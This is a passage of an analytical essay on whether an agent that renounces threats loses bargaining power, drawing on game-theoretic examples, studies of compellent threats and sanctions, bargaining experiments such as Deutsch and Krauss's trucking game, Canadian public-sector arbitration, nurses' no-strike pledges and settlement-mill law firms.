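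B would like to tell A how much it is willing to bear, but A has no reason to believe B, which would claim to be ready for war however much it stood to lose. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice. Their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. A state can make its words more believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing troops. But Fearon points out that such steps are often convincing because they create a real risk of war.

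B's decision to fight in this example is not a threat, because B is then better off fighting than accepting what A has left it. Threat restraint therefore cannot prevent every war of this kind.

The same trade-off affects threats. Suppose an armed agent demands money from a restrained one, with no deal at stake. An attack would cost the armed agent 10 and would do the victim between 10 and 50 of harm, and only the victim knows how much. The victim pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm. A demand for 10 always succeeds. A demand for 20 fails a quarter of the time, but it brings in more on average:

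0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5

Even an agent that gives in whenever doing so is better for it will therefore suffer some attacks. If the two agents also had a surplus of 100 to share, the armed agent would lose its share of that too when a demand failed, so it would do best to make a demand that every victim would accept.

### Deals that nobody can guarantee

States may also fight when they have no secrets. Suppose A and B share 100 every year, and next year's 100 is worth 90 to them now. B would win a war 70% of the time this year but only 30% of the time from next year on, because A is growing stronger. The winner would take everything from then on, and war would cost B 200. If B fights now, it expects:

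0.7 × 1,000 − 200 = 500

If B waits, A will use its new strength to take 90 a year, and B will accept because war would be no better by then. Even if A gives B the whole 100 this year, waiting is worth only 190 to B, so B attacks.

Both would prefer a deal in which B gets 60 a year forever. It would be worth 600 to B and 400 to A, and A can expect no more than 300 from war. But B knows that A will want to break the deal next year. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, rather than a later attack.

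B would have no reason to attack if it knew that A would never exploit its new strength. A's refusal to carry out threats would partly reassure B, but in Fearon's model A doesn't need to threaten anyone. It takes what it wants and leaves B to decide whether to fight. To reassure B fully, A would also have to renounce such seizures or limit its own strength, which Fearon thinks a rising state may have good reason to do.

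Large advantages from striking first cause a similar problem. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100. Each would win all of it 75% of the time if it attacked first, but would lose the equivalent of 20 by fighting. Each then needs at least 55 to accept peace, and no division can give both that much. Such an attack isn't a threat either, so never carrying out threats helps only if the agent also gives up its ability to strike. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but thought they leave less room for a deal when other problems arise.

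### When both sides commit at once

Threats cause conflict more directly when two sides commit to incompatible demands, as Schelling's letter-writers did when each swore an oath before hearing of the other's. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list such commitments among the ways fully rational sides can end up fighting.

We can work out how often this would happen between two careful agents. Take the earlier bargain again, with 100 to share, harm of 30 and an own cost of 10. Before they meet, each can secretly bind itself to attack unless it gets 60. If neither does so, they split evenly. If one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both do, they fight and lose 40 each. Let *s* be the chance that the other side has bound itself. Binding and not binding are equally good when:

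60 − 100*s* = 50 − 10*s*

This gives *s* = 1/9. Each side binds itself one time in nine, so they fight one time in 81, and each gets 48.9 on average. An agent known never to bind itself would get 40, because its counterpart could bind itself every time without risk. If the binding demand were 90 instead of 60, two agents that can bind themselves would fight about 20% of the time and get 32 each on average, but an agent known never to bind itself would get 10.

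Restraint gives no advantage here because an armed agent can always choose not to commit itself to a threat, and it then does at least as well as a restrained agent. If armed agents judge these risks correctly, restraint can help only by making counterparts behave less dangerously. Otherwise, it helps only when armed agents fight more often than is good for them, perhaps because they misjudge each other or cannot drop a disposition that is no longer useful.

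### The break-even point

Suppose, then, that we don't know why armed agents fight, only how often. In the same bargain, two armed agents get 50 each if they agree and lose 40 each if the talks break down. If *q* is the chance of a breakdown, each expects:

50 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q* = 50 − 90*q*

A restrained agent gets 40 from an armed counterpart if they agree, because only the counterpart can threaten, and it loses 30 if they don't. If *r* is the chance of a breakdown between them, it expects:

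40 × (1 − *r*) − 30 × *r* = 40 − 70*r*

Restraint pays if 90*q* − 70*r* is more than 10.

If restraint prevents all breakdowns, *r* is zero and *q* only has to exceed 1/9, or about 11%. Each prevented breakdown turns a loss of 40 into a gain of 40, an improvement of 80 that offsets accepting 10 less in eight other bargains.

If restraint leaves breakdowns as likely as before, *q* has to exceed 1/2. The agent is then 10 worse off whenever the talks succeed, and 10 better off whenever they fail because it doesn't pay for an attack of its own. The saving therefore comes mainly from having fewer breakdowns, and much less from making each one cheaper:

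| Chance of breakdown under restraint, compared with *q* | Restraint pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11% |
| A quarter | 14% |
| Half | 18% |
| Three quarters | 27% |
| The same | 50% |

We have some reason to expect *r* to be lower than *q*. Two armed agents can make incompatible commitments, and each has to guess what the other will do and how much the other can bear. An armed agent facing a restrained one has to guess only how much the restrained agent can bear.

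But *r* is unlikely to be zero. The armed agent may guess wrong, or the restrained agent may refuse on principle to give in to threats. The restrained agent may also hold out because it expects punishment anyway, as in Myerson's account of deterrence. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the steps a coercer takes to make its threat convincing can also make its promise to spare the target less convincing. The restrained agent cannot solve this problem, because the promise is the armed agent's to make.

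### Changing the stakes

The same calculation works for any surplus *S*, harm *H* and own cost *C*. If restraint prevents all breakdowns, it pays when *q* is above:

(*H* − *C*)/(*S* + 2*H* + 2*C*)

If it leaves breakdowns as likely as before, *q* has to be above:

(*H* − *C*)/(*H* + *C*)

Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Surplus | Harm | Own cost | Break-even if restraint prevents all breakdowns | Break-even if it prevents none |
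|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 21% | 71% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 2% | 50% |
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 25% | 50% |

Restraint is most attractive when the deal is large and attacks hurt the attacker nearly as much as the victim. Two firms that have a valuable partnership and could threaten each other with an expensive lawsuit might be in this position. Restraint is least attractive when attacks do great harm to the victim and little to the attacker. More destructive weapons make breakdowns worse, but they also let an armed agent demand more from a restrained one. If the harm to the attacker stays fixed, the break-even point keeps rising with the harm to the victim, though it never passes 50% if restraint prevents all breakdowns.

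Risk aversion makes restraint more attractive. Suppose an agent starts with 40 and values money by its square root, so that losing its last few units hurts far more than gaining a few extra helps. A fight between two armed agents would leave it with nothing. If the terms stay the same, its break-even point falls from 11% to about 6% when restraint prevents all breakdowns, and from 50% to about 15% when restraint prevents none. But a counterpart that knows how much the agent fears a fight may demand more.

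Known restraint may also attract threats. So far, the possibility of an attack has affected the terms of every bargain with an armed counterpart. Suppose instead that armed agents often ignore their weapons and split evenly, and that threats, spoken or unspoken, matter in only some of their bargains. Let *q* now be the chance of a breakdown in those bargains. If a restrained agent faces threats *k* times as often as an armed one but never suffers a breakdown, restraint pays when:

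*q* > *k*/9

If restraint doubles the number of threats, the break-even point rises from 11% to 22%. If it makes threats nine times as common, restraint never leaves the agent better off. But if restraint doesn't make breakdowns any rarer when the agent is threatened, the agent would do better to be armed once threats become more than an eighth more common, however often the talks fail.

### When some counterparts are restrained too

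The calculation also changes when an agent meets others like itself. Let *m* be the share of counterparts who are restrained, and suppose that only two armed agents ever fight. An armed agent gets 60 from each restrained counterpart and expects 50 − 90*q* from each armed one. A restrained agent gets 50 from its own kind and 40 from armed counterparts. Restraint therefore costs 10 in every bargain and saves 90*q* in each bargain with an armed counterpart, so it pays when:

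*q* × (1 − *m*) > 1/9

Suppose *q* is 20%. If everyone else is armed, a restrained agent gets 40 and the others get 32. As more agents become restrained, armed agents get into fewer fights and meet more agents they can exploit. When four ninths of the population are restrained, both kinds get 44.4. Beyond that point, an agent does better to be armed, although everyone would get 50 if all were restrained. Doves in the Hawk-Dove game similarly lose their advantage as they become more common.

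An agent choosing only for itself therefore has the least reason to be restrained when most others already are. This would change if it were restrained only toward other restrained agents, or if its choice influenced theirs.

### How often threats between states fail

In real bargains *q* is unknown, but researchers have counted how often states give in to threats. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. He left out threats meant only to deter, threats made during a war, and threats against rebels or other non-state groups.

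The target complied in full in 87 of Sechser's cases, or 41%. Half of the threats accompanied by troop movements or another show of force succeeded, compared with an eighth of those without one. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, counts a threat as successful only if the target complied in full before the challenger used any force. Just over 30% of Sechser's cases meet this stricter test. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count them. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) finds that 30% of nuclear threats made to compel other states succeed.

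Most of these threats failed, but a failed threat leads to a fight only if the threatener carries it out. Sechser recorded whether each challenger used force, but his article gives no total. The records on economic sanctions are more helpful. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes the TIES dataset of 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions. It defines sanctions as limits on economic relations meant to make a country change its policies, which can include tariffs, asset freezes and cuts in aid. Nearly half the cases are purely trade disputes.

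The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. It is 27% if only full or partial surrender by the target counts and cases with no known outcome are treated as failures. It rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count and cases with no known outcome are left out.

In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) followed 625 of the threats in this dataset from start to finish, counting full or partial surrender as success:

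| What happened | Threats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in before any sanctions | 134 | 21% |
| The target held out and the sender did nothing | 206 | 33% |
| The sender imposed sanctions and the target then gave in | 93 | 15% |
| The sender imposed sanctions and the target still held out | 192 | 31% |

Senders carried out 285 of the 625 threats, or 46%. If *q* were 46%, restraint would leave the agent clearly better off if it prevented all breakdowns, and slightly worse off if it prevented none. But sanctions are usually milder than the breakdown in the example, where both sides attack and lose the whole deal. They often interrupt only part of a relationship, and nearly a third of those imposed ended with the target giving in.

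A more serious problem is that these figures cover only bargains in which someone made an open threat. A restrained agent may get worse terms whenever its counterpart could threaten it, even if nobody mentions the possibility, so to find *q* we would have to count every bargain in which a threat is possible. If states carry out 46% of open threats, *q* would reach 1/9 only if open threats arose in about a quarter of bargains between armed states.

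### Threats that nobody records

The most effective threats are the hardest to count, because when a state gives way after foreseeing the consequences of refusing, there may be no demand, crisis or dataset entry. Fearon mentions that talk of military action in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more willing to sell Louisiana. If he had offered to sell before any such talk, historians might have seen only a purchase. Sechser warns that two older datasets on international disputes may miss even some explicit threats, because they leave out cases where the target complied at once and no crisis followed. His own dataset includes these cases but leaves out unspoken demands.

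Missing successes make threats look less effective and more dangerous than they are. Suppose the senders in the sanctions data gained 10 from each success and lost 10 from each round of sanctions, as in the example with no surplus to share. They would have gained 2,270 from the 227 successes and lost 2,850 from the 285 rounds of sanctions, a net loss of almost 1 per threat. To break even on the recorded threats, they could have lost only about 8 per round. But a state that loses on its recorded threats might still profit from its reputation, if other states concede before it threatens them.

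Selection also affects which targets are sanctioned after a threat. Targets that fear sanctions enough to give in can do so when threatened, so the sender imposes sanctions mostly on those determined to resist. This could explain why only a third of imposed sanctions succeed, even if threatening them is useful.

Morgan and Kobayashi tested the bargaining theory behind this explanation and found little support for it. The theory predicts that threats will succeed more often when the issue matters more to the sender, because the target will expect the sender to follow through. But in their main analysis, threats over security issues, which they assumed were especially important to senders, succeeded less often. The theory also predicts that senders will impose sanctions less often when these would be very costly to the target, because a target that holds out despite such costs is probably determined.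 In fact, senders imposed them more often in such cases. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to take very little notice of each other, at least in the way the theory predicts.

If that is right, restraint has both a smaller benefit and a smaller downside. A counterpart that ignores an agent's restraint won't demand better terms because of it, but it won't become less likely to fight either. The agent would then expect 50 − 80*q* instead of 50 − 90*q*, because it would avoid only the losses from its own attacks. That gain is small, but the agent would give up nothing to get it.

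Stronger states also do worse with open threats than we might expect. In Sechser's data, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36% of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60% of the time. Nuclear-armed challengers facing targets without nuclear weapons succeeded only 18% of the time. Selection could explain some of this, since weak states may give a powerful neighbour what it wants before it asks, leaving only the hardest disputes for open threats. *Standoffs* finds few signs of this among nuclear powers. Many of their failed demands concerned matters the target could have conceded without much harm to its security, such as North Korea's seizure of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968. A statistical model that allows for selection also shows no clear advantage for nuclear powers.

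These comparisons are between stronger and weaker armed states, so they don't show what a state would lose by giving up threats altogether. But they suggest that greater power to harm may improve the terms by less than Nash's method implies. If an armed counterpart could gain only 5 from the agent's restraint instead of 10, the break-even point would fall from 11% to about 6% when restraint prevents all breakdowns.

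## What has happened to people who lacked a threat or gave one up?

In a laboratory, researchers can take away one side's means of threatening, keep everything else the same and see how both sides fare, which they cannot do in disputes between states.

### Two trucks and a narrow road

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1960 as *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining*. Women who worked for a telephone company played in pairs, one running an imaginary trucking firm called Acme and the other a firm called Bolt. Under the rules given in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), a player earned 60 cents for each delivery, minus 1 cent for every second the trip took. The quickest route for both trucks included a one-lane stretch, which they entered from opposite ends. If they met, one had to back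 up. Each player also had a longer road to herself, but she lost 10 cents whenever she took it.

The players made 20 trips and could not talk to each other. They would have done best by taking turns on the narrow road. Some pairs had no gates. In other pairs, Acme had a gate that she could close against Bolt, and in the rest both players had one. Sixteen pairs played each version, with these average results in cents over the 20 trips:

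| Gates | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 81 | 203 |
| Acme only | −119 | −287 | −406 |
| Both | −407 | −469 | −875 |

When only Acme had a gate, she did about 170 cents better than Bolt, compared with about 40 cents better when neither had one, so the objection to restraint is right on that point. But getting a gate too would not have helped Bolt. When Acme had a gate, Bolt lost 287 cents without one and 469 cents with one. Acme's gate also hurt Acme, who made a profit when neither player had a gate and a loss when only she did.

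Bolt could also have done better by always giving way. If she had taken the long road on every trip, she would have lost 200, less than her average loss in either version with an armed Acme. The typical unarmed player lost more because she wasted time contesting a road she could not hold.

Deutsch and Krauss later gave the players headsets so they could talk. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), this made no significant difference to earnings, partly because the players found it awkward to start a conversation with a stranger and said little. In a third experiment, the players had to say something on every trip. Pairs with one gate then did almost as well as pairs with none, but pairs with two gates hardly improved. Deutsch reported the same order in *The Face of Bargaining*: players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could threaten, somewhat less when one could,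 and got the most possible only when neither could.

Deutsch and Krauss thought that people resist threats because giving in to one is humiliating. PsyBlog's example is a neighbour who asks you to water her plants while she is away. You might gladly agree, but not if she adds that she will leave her television on at full volume if you refuse. Nash's method does not account for this resentment. If it is common, an agent that makes threats gains less from them than the method implies, and has to carry them out more often.

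### Was the gate really a threat?

Critics soon challenged these conclusions. Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, names several, including the psychologist Harold Kelley, who published his criticism in 1965. One difficulty is that a gate can be used for more than threats. Acme could close its gate to force Bolt to back up, then reopen it and drive through first. A player who does this is taking the road, much as Fearon's rising state takes territory. She gains from the act itself, so it does not count as carrying out a threat in the sense used here. An agent that gave up only threats could still use a gate in this way.

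The experiment is therefore better evidence about the power to obstruct than about the willingness to punish. It does resemble the case of an agent known never to carry out threats in one way, because both players could see who had a gate and nobody could bluff.

The money was also imaginary, so players may have cared more about winning than about earning. In 1966 Philip Gallo repeated the two-gate game and let some pairs play for real money. Those pairs generally made a profit, while pairs playing for imaginary money lost heavily. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong also cites two studies in which players learned to cope with the gates and earned more as the game went on. Two armed players may therefore start with a high chance of breakdown and lower it through practice, which reduces the benefit of restraint in the break-even calculation.

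Attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. Mack reports that Borah replicated the experiment and concluded that the results probably came from the length of the longer road and from differences between the versions that were unrelated to threats. Borah then gave bargainers the power to deliver electric shocks. He told some that the shock was a way to make the other side yield, told others that it was a warning of worse to come, and gave the rest no explanation. The shocks did not significantly change how well the bargainers did in any of these cases. But in 1969 Froman and Cohen designed a different bargaining game to avoid the problems critics had found, and bargainers again reached less efficient agreements when threats were available.

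Mack also describes a computer-run experiment by Meeker, Shure and Moore (1964), in which pairs who both used threats earned significantly less in total than pairs in which at least one player avoided them. The difference depended mainly on how cooperative the players had been before the game began, so it may not show that restraint itself raises earnings. People who avoid threats may also be easier to deal with in other ways, and a training adjustment or a public vow might not reproduce those qualities. Meeker and colleagues also thought that a quick and consistent counter-threat could contain a belligerent player, but a restrained agent cannot respond that way.

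Mack's own experiment tested whether players' ignorance of each other's payoffs was to blame. He had 96 pairs of students each play a version of the trucking game 30 times. In half the pairs, the players had full information about each other's payoffs, and in the rest they had only some, but this made no difference to how they played. The students' personalities, including how cooperative and emotionally stable they were, had more effect.

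### A weak player with a useful threat

In *Threat in a Two-Person Game* (1970), Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport found a situation in which threats did help the player who made them. Ten pairs played the same small game for 300 rounds. If both players follow their immediate interests, one does much better than the other. The disadvantaged player can hurt both of them by changing her choice, and the favoured player can prevent this by making a concession.

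A disadvantaged player who never threatened and won no concession would have earned 2,400 points, or 8 a round. Six of the ten disadvantaged players earned more. The most successful of them lost nothing by threatening, because the other player always conceded and the threat never had to be carried out. Schelling described this outcome.

The other four gained nothing by having the threat available. The figure of 2,400 also depends on the assumption that a player who makes no threats gets no concessions, but people are often more generous than that, as most proposers were in Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's impunity game. Players in Guyer and Rapoport's game may therefore have lost less by not making threats than the six players' gains suggest.

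Threats may have worked better here than on the narrow road because the favoured player could comply easily. He only had to make a different choice, and he had 300 rounds to learn what would happen if he didn't. He also had nothing to threaten in return, since he was already getting what he wanted. These conditions are close to the earlier example in which only one side can threaten, so we can learn little from them about an agent whose counterpart can make threats.

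### Pretending to be stubborn

While the experiments with gates and concessions tested the power to harm, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) studied the power to refuse in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*. They tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory by adding computer players that never lowered their demands. As the theory predicts, some flexible people imitated these players. Others opened with demands low enough to be compatible with those of the stubborn players, which let them settle at once for the smaller share.

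The human players also made aggressive demands more often, and took longer to agree, than the theory predicts. Delay already reduces the value of a deal in Abreu and Gul's model. If people hold out longer than it predicts, they lose more, and someone who settles early has more to gain.

People who overestimate what stubbornness will gain them may also be slow to moderate their demands on someone they know to be flexible. Embrey and colleagues studied bargaining in which anyone might be stubborn, so their results bear on how much conflict could be avoided, not on what an agent loses once its counterparts are sure it will give way.

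Other predictions about commitment have also had weak support in laboratory experiments. *To Commit or not to Commit?* tests a model in which two parties negotiate over a public good without knowing each other's costs. The model predicts that they are less likely to agree if one of them commits in advance. This effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for people who were not simply trying to maximize their payoffs.

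### Canadian workers who may not strike

Many public employees in Canada have no right to strike. If they can't agree with their employer on a new contract, an arbitrator sets binding terms. Currie and McConnell (1991), in *Collective Bargaining in the Public Sector*, compared public-sector contracts under different Canadian laws. Disputes cost less under compulsory arbitration than where workers could strike or where no law on bargaining existed, and wages were higher than under any of the other arrangements.

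On these results, workers who lost the right to strike gained better pay and had fewer disputes. Employers saved on disputes but paid more in wages. Dachis and Hebdon (2010) point out in *The Laws of Unintended Consequence* that neither the original study nor a 1996 comment on it by Morley Gunderson, Robert Hebdon and Douglas Hyatt used data from after 1985. Dachis and Hebdon looked at more recent contracts and found that compulsory arbitration raised public-sector wages by about 1.2% per settlement. Campolieti, Hebdon and Dachis (2016) also found higher wages under arbitration in *Collective Bargaining in the Canadian Public Sector, 1978–2008*.

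Evidence from the United States is less favourable to arbitration, though it doesn't suggest that arbitration leaves workers worse off. The economist Richard Freeman concluded in a review that compulsory arbitration reduces strikes and has no clear effect on wages. A briefing paper from the Economic Policy Institute found no difference in wages between binding arbitration and mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides agree but cannot impose terms.

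Workers do worse when they lose the strike, or most of its force, and get nothing binding in return. In some Canadian workplaces, the law requires essential staff to keep working and allows only the others to strike. Chaykowski (2019), in *Time to Tweak or Re-boot?*, notes that those who walk out often have little prospect of putting economic pressure on the employer. Campolieti and colleagues found that this arrangement goes with lower wages. The Economic Policy Institute found something similar for fact-finding, a common last step in American public-sector disputes, in which a neutral person investigates and recommends terms that neither side has to accept:

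| Arrangement | Wages | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory arbitration, Canada | About 1.2% higher per settlement | Dachis and Hebdon |
| Only non-essential staff may strike, Canada | Lower | Campolieti and colleagues |
| Binding arbitration compared with mediation, US | No difference | Economic Policy Institute |
| Fact-finding compared with other procedures, US | 2–5% lower | Economic Policy Institute |

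We can compare these wage effects with the pay workers save by not striking. Between 1979 and 2007, Canadian public-sector workers lost an average of 0.6 working days a year to strikes and lockouts. About three quarters of them were covered by union contracts, so that is roughly 0.8 days per covered worker, or 0.3% of a 250-day working year. Some of these workers had no right to strike, so those who did must have lost more. But even if they lost twice as much, never striking would save them only about 0.6% of a year's pay.

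A union that gave up strikes and received nothing in return would probably lose, because it seldom struck and the pay it saved would be too little to make up for a 2–5% fall in wages. If arbitration also raises its wages by 1.2%, it gains from both the higher wages and the avoided strikes. For an individual union, though, a strike can be very expensive. By 2010, the average public-sector strike in Canada lasted more than two months, and two months without pay costs a worker 17% of a year's wages. It would take about 14 years of a 1.2% rise to earn that back.

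### What the wage figures leave out

Workers under arbitration keep leverage that a restrained agent lacks, because the arbitrator can impose terms on the employer. The employer therefore gains nothing by simply refusing to raise its offer. In Ontario, arbitrators decided 33% of public-sector settlements between 2001 and 2017, according to Chaykowski, and the two sides negotiated most of the rest knowing that a dispute could end that way. He adds that the Supreme Court of Canada has ruled that the right to strike is essential to meaningful collective bargaining, and that if a government restricts it, workers must have some other meaningful way to resolve disputes, a protection that an agent lacks if it simply announces its restraint.

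The wages that arbitrators award may also depend on strikes elsewhere. If an arbitrator considers the pay of similar workers, some of whom won it by striking or threatening to, a union that never strikes benefits from other unions' threats. The dove in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation was similarly safe among retaliators. If every union gave up strikes, arbitrators would have fewer contracts won through strikes or threats to use as comparisons, and the premium might shrink.

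Governments also tend to choose arbitration for police officers, firefighters and hospital staff, whose strikes would do the most damage and who might be well paid under any system. Studies that follow contracts over time and across provinces can account for some of these differences, but probably not all.

A legal ban on strikes also differs from known restraint, because workers may strike anyway. In a large American sample, Currie and McConnell (1994) found that strikes were as frequent and as long where they were illegal and employers had no duty to bargain as where they were legal and employers had that duty. In 1981, for example, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out although federal law forbade them to strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Employers cannot be certain that workers like these won't strike, so we can't infer from the terms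 these workers get how much they would lose if employers were certain.

Dachis and Hebdon's results also suggest that a stronger strike threat doesn't always bring workers better terms. They found that banning temporary replacement workers during strikes, as British Columbia and Quebec do, lowers wages, cuts investment and employment, and makes strikes longer and more likely, even though a ban should raise wages by making strikes more painful for employers. Laws that guarantee strikers their jobs back were also associated with lower wages and with longer and more frequent strikes. The finding on replacement bans contradicts earlier research, so we shouldn't rely on it heavily. A plausible explanation is that firms that expect more disruption may invest less, which leaves workers less to bargain over. Nash's method cannot capture this loss because it takes the surplus as fixed.

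### Nurses who promised not to strike

Two nurses' organisations were closer to an agent known never to carry out threats than workers legally banned from striking, because they gave up strikes voluntarily and said so publicly. The American Nurses Association began a programme in 1946 to bargain over pay and conditions through its state associations. In 1950 it adopted a no-strike policy, hoping hospitals would respond by negotiating in good faith. But the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 had freed non-profit hospitals from any federal duty to bargain with their staff, and many refused to bargain. The nurses had given up their main source of pressure without first getting anything enforceable in return.

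In 1966, nurses in the San Francisco area threatened to resign together and won large pay rises. Two years later, the national nurses' association dropped its no-strike policy. In 1974, Congress extended the duty to bargain to non-profit hospitals and required health workers' unions to give ten days' notice before striking.

Whether the San Francisco resignations were a threat depends on what the nurses wanted. A nurse who would rather leave than keep working for her current pay is giving a warning when she says so, and a restrained agent could do the same. But if the nurses hoped to withdraw their resignations and return on better terms, the resignations were in effect a strike. Most of the nurses probably wanted to keep their jobs, so this episode looks more like a successful threat than a warning.

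The Royal College of Nursing in Britain did better from its restraint, at least for a time. Its rules banned strikes, and it kept to them in 1982 while other health unions took industrial action in a long pay dispute. The following year the government set up an independent body to recommend nurses' pay. Ministers presented it partly as recognition that nurses had not taken industrial action, and made clear that groups that took such action could lose their place in the system.

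The arrangement was weaker than arbitration because the government could decide how far to follow the recommendations. In 1995, nurses were offered a national rise of 1% and had to negotiate anything more with local hospitals. The College's members voted that year to end the absolute ban on industrial action, though they kept a rule against action that would harm patients. They first went on strike in December 2019, in Northern Ireland, where nurses earned less than those elsewhere in the United Kingdom. The Northern Ireland government restored equal pay early in 2020.

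The College's first strikes in England, in December 2022, had a more mixed result, gaining something for nurses but also for health workers who never went on strike. The government had proposed a 3.5% rise for the following year, and after the strikes it offered 5% and a one-off payment. The College's members rejected this as too little, but most other health unions accepted it, so the nurses received it anyway. The College then held another ballot on strikes, but turnout was too low for them to continue.

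Neither organisation's restraint was as firm as the kind considered here, since both could change their rules by a vote and eventually did. Employers presumably knew this, which may have given them some reason to treat nurses better than people who could never strike. Yet the American hospitals refused to bargain even with nurses who might still change their minds. The hospitals also knew that nurses would be reluctant to abandon patients, with or without a policy, so it is hard to say how much of the nurses' weakness came from the promise itself.

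American nurses kept the benefits of restraint only as long as hospitals chose to provide them, and British nurses only as long as ministers did. Canadian workers under arbitration have a legal right to a decision, and their wages have held up better.

### Law firms that almost never go to trial

Some American injury lawyers have a reputation for not suing. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls their firms "settlement mills" in *Run-of-the-Mill Justice* (2009) and *Sunlight and Settlement Mills* (2011). These firms advertise heavily, take on very large numbers of clients, most of them hurt in road accidents, and settle nearly all the claims with insurance companies. They seldom file a lawsuit and almost never take one to trial, and insurers know this because they deal with the same firms repeatedly.

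Insurers respond to more than the power to sue, since otherwise these firms' clients would get very little. Engstrom found that how clients fare depends on the size of the claim. Those with minor injuries tend to do as well as they would with a conventional lawyer, and sometimes better, while those with serious injuries tend to get less than their claims are worth. The firms and insurers settle claims by rough formulas based on past settlements, with little attention to what a jury would award.

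The distinction between threats and warnings helps to explain this pattern. Suppose a client with a sprained neck has a 60% chance of winning $8,000 at trial, and a trial would cost her side $15,000. On average she would lose by suing:

0.6 × $8,000 − $15,000 = −$10,200

An insurer has reason to doubt any firm's threat to sue over a small claim, so a person with such a claim loses little by hiring a firm that never goes to trial. The insurer may still pay her, because disputing the claim also costs money, and a firm that settles thousands of claims quickly saves the insurer a good deal of trouble.

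Suppose another client has a 60% chance of winning $500,000 at a trial that would cost her $50,000. Suing is worth $250,000 to her on average. If a conventional lawyer says he will sue unless the insurer offers more than that, he is giving a warning, because his client would be better off in court than with a lower offer. If the insurer knows that her firm never goes to trial, it can offer her much less.

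The clients who lose most are therefore those whose lawyers have given up more than threats. An agent that renounced only threats would still take the $500,000 claim to court, and would give up only the lawsuits that cost more than they are worth. But it would have to convince the other side that it would still sue, just as a union that gives up threats but not strikes has to convince the employer that it would still strike. An insurer that has seen a firm settle every case for ten years may not believe the firm would sue over the next one, however large.

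Engstrom's evidence is also limited. Settlements are usually private, so she relied largely on interviews and on court and disciplinary records. Settlement mills also differ from conventional firms in more than their reluctance to sue. Their lawyers spend little time on each case, and some clients hardly meet a lawyer. A seriously injured client may get less because nobody has documented her injuries properly, even if the insurer would have feared a lawsuit. The firms' owners also have different interests from their clients, because a quick, modest settlement can earn a firm more per hour than a better one that takes years.

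A client who learns that her firm won't go to trial can sometimes leave it for one that will. Insurers have some reason to offer enough to keep her from leaving, so even a firm that never sues may get part of its leverage from the firms that do.

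## Can an agent give up threats and keep most of its bargaining power?

The clients of settlement mills and the nurses who promised not to strike did badly partly because their side had given up more than threats. An agent can therefore keep some leverage by giving up less. It can also make itself harder to threaten, or change what happens when talks fail. We can compare these remedies using the earlier bargain, in which the two sides have 100 to share and carrying out a threat takes 30 from the target and 10 from the threatener. In that bargain, an agent that has renounced all harm gets 40 when its counterpart can still make threats.

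### Giving up less

Suppose the agent never attacks first but is certain to strike back. A counterpart that attacks will lose 40, with 10 from its own attack and 30 from the reply, and the agent will also lose 40. Since an attack no longer hurts the agent more than the counterpart, the split returns to 50–50. The agent gives up only the extra 10 it could have taken from counterparts that cannot threaten it.

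Striking back is still a threat, because an agent that does so after an attack loses another 10 and gains nothing. The agent now loses 40 in a breakdown instead of 30, and the two sides may disagree about who started the fight. The counterpart also has to know which acts will bring retaliation. Schelling advised tying threats to visible deeds and leaving little to judgment, because once a threat has failed, both sides will look for an excuse not to carry it out.

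He also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones. A government that receives foreign aid may not believe that the donor will end all aid over some misused funds. It is more likely to believe that the donor will make a small cut for each misuse, especially after the first few. An agent that retaliates in small steps also loses less if it mistakes an accident for an attack.

Alternatively, the agent can renounce all harm, including retaliation, but keep the right to refuse a deal. It still gets only 40 from an armed counterpart, but it avoids the much larger losses of an agent that accepts anything better than being attacked. The two sides may reach no deal if each insists on more than the other will concede. The counterpart must also believe that the agent has kept the right to refuse, so the agent may have to refuse a few low-stakes deals openly.

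### Refusing to give in

An agent that harms nobody can recover the missing 10 by visibly committing to accept no less than 50, whatever anyone threatens. The armed counterpart can then either take 50 or attack and lose 10, so it takes 50.

But if the counterpart has already bound itself to attack unless it gets 60, the agent will lose 30. If *p* is the chance of this, refusing is worth:

50 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* = 50 − 80*p*

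Giving in is worth 40, so refusing is better only if *p* is below 1/8. Before the counterpart commits itself, the agent therefore needs to show that it won't yield.

Schelling thought the best defence was to act before anyone could make a threat, and the next best was to be bound to act. A police officer who writes a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver cannot be talked out of issuing it. Time locks stop bank staff from opening the vault for a robber. Some trucks carried signs stating that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. The sign matters as much as the lock, since a robber who doesn't know about the lock may still attack the driver.

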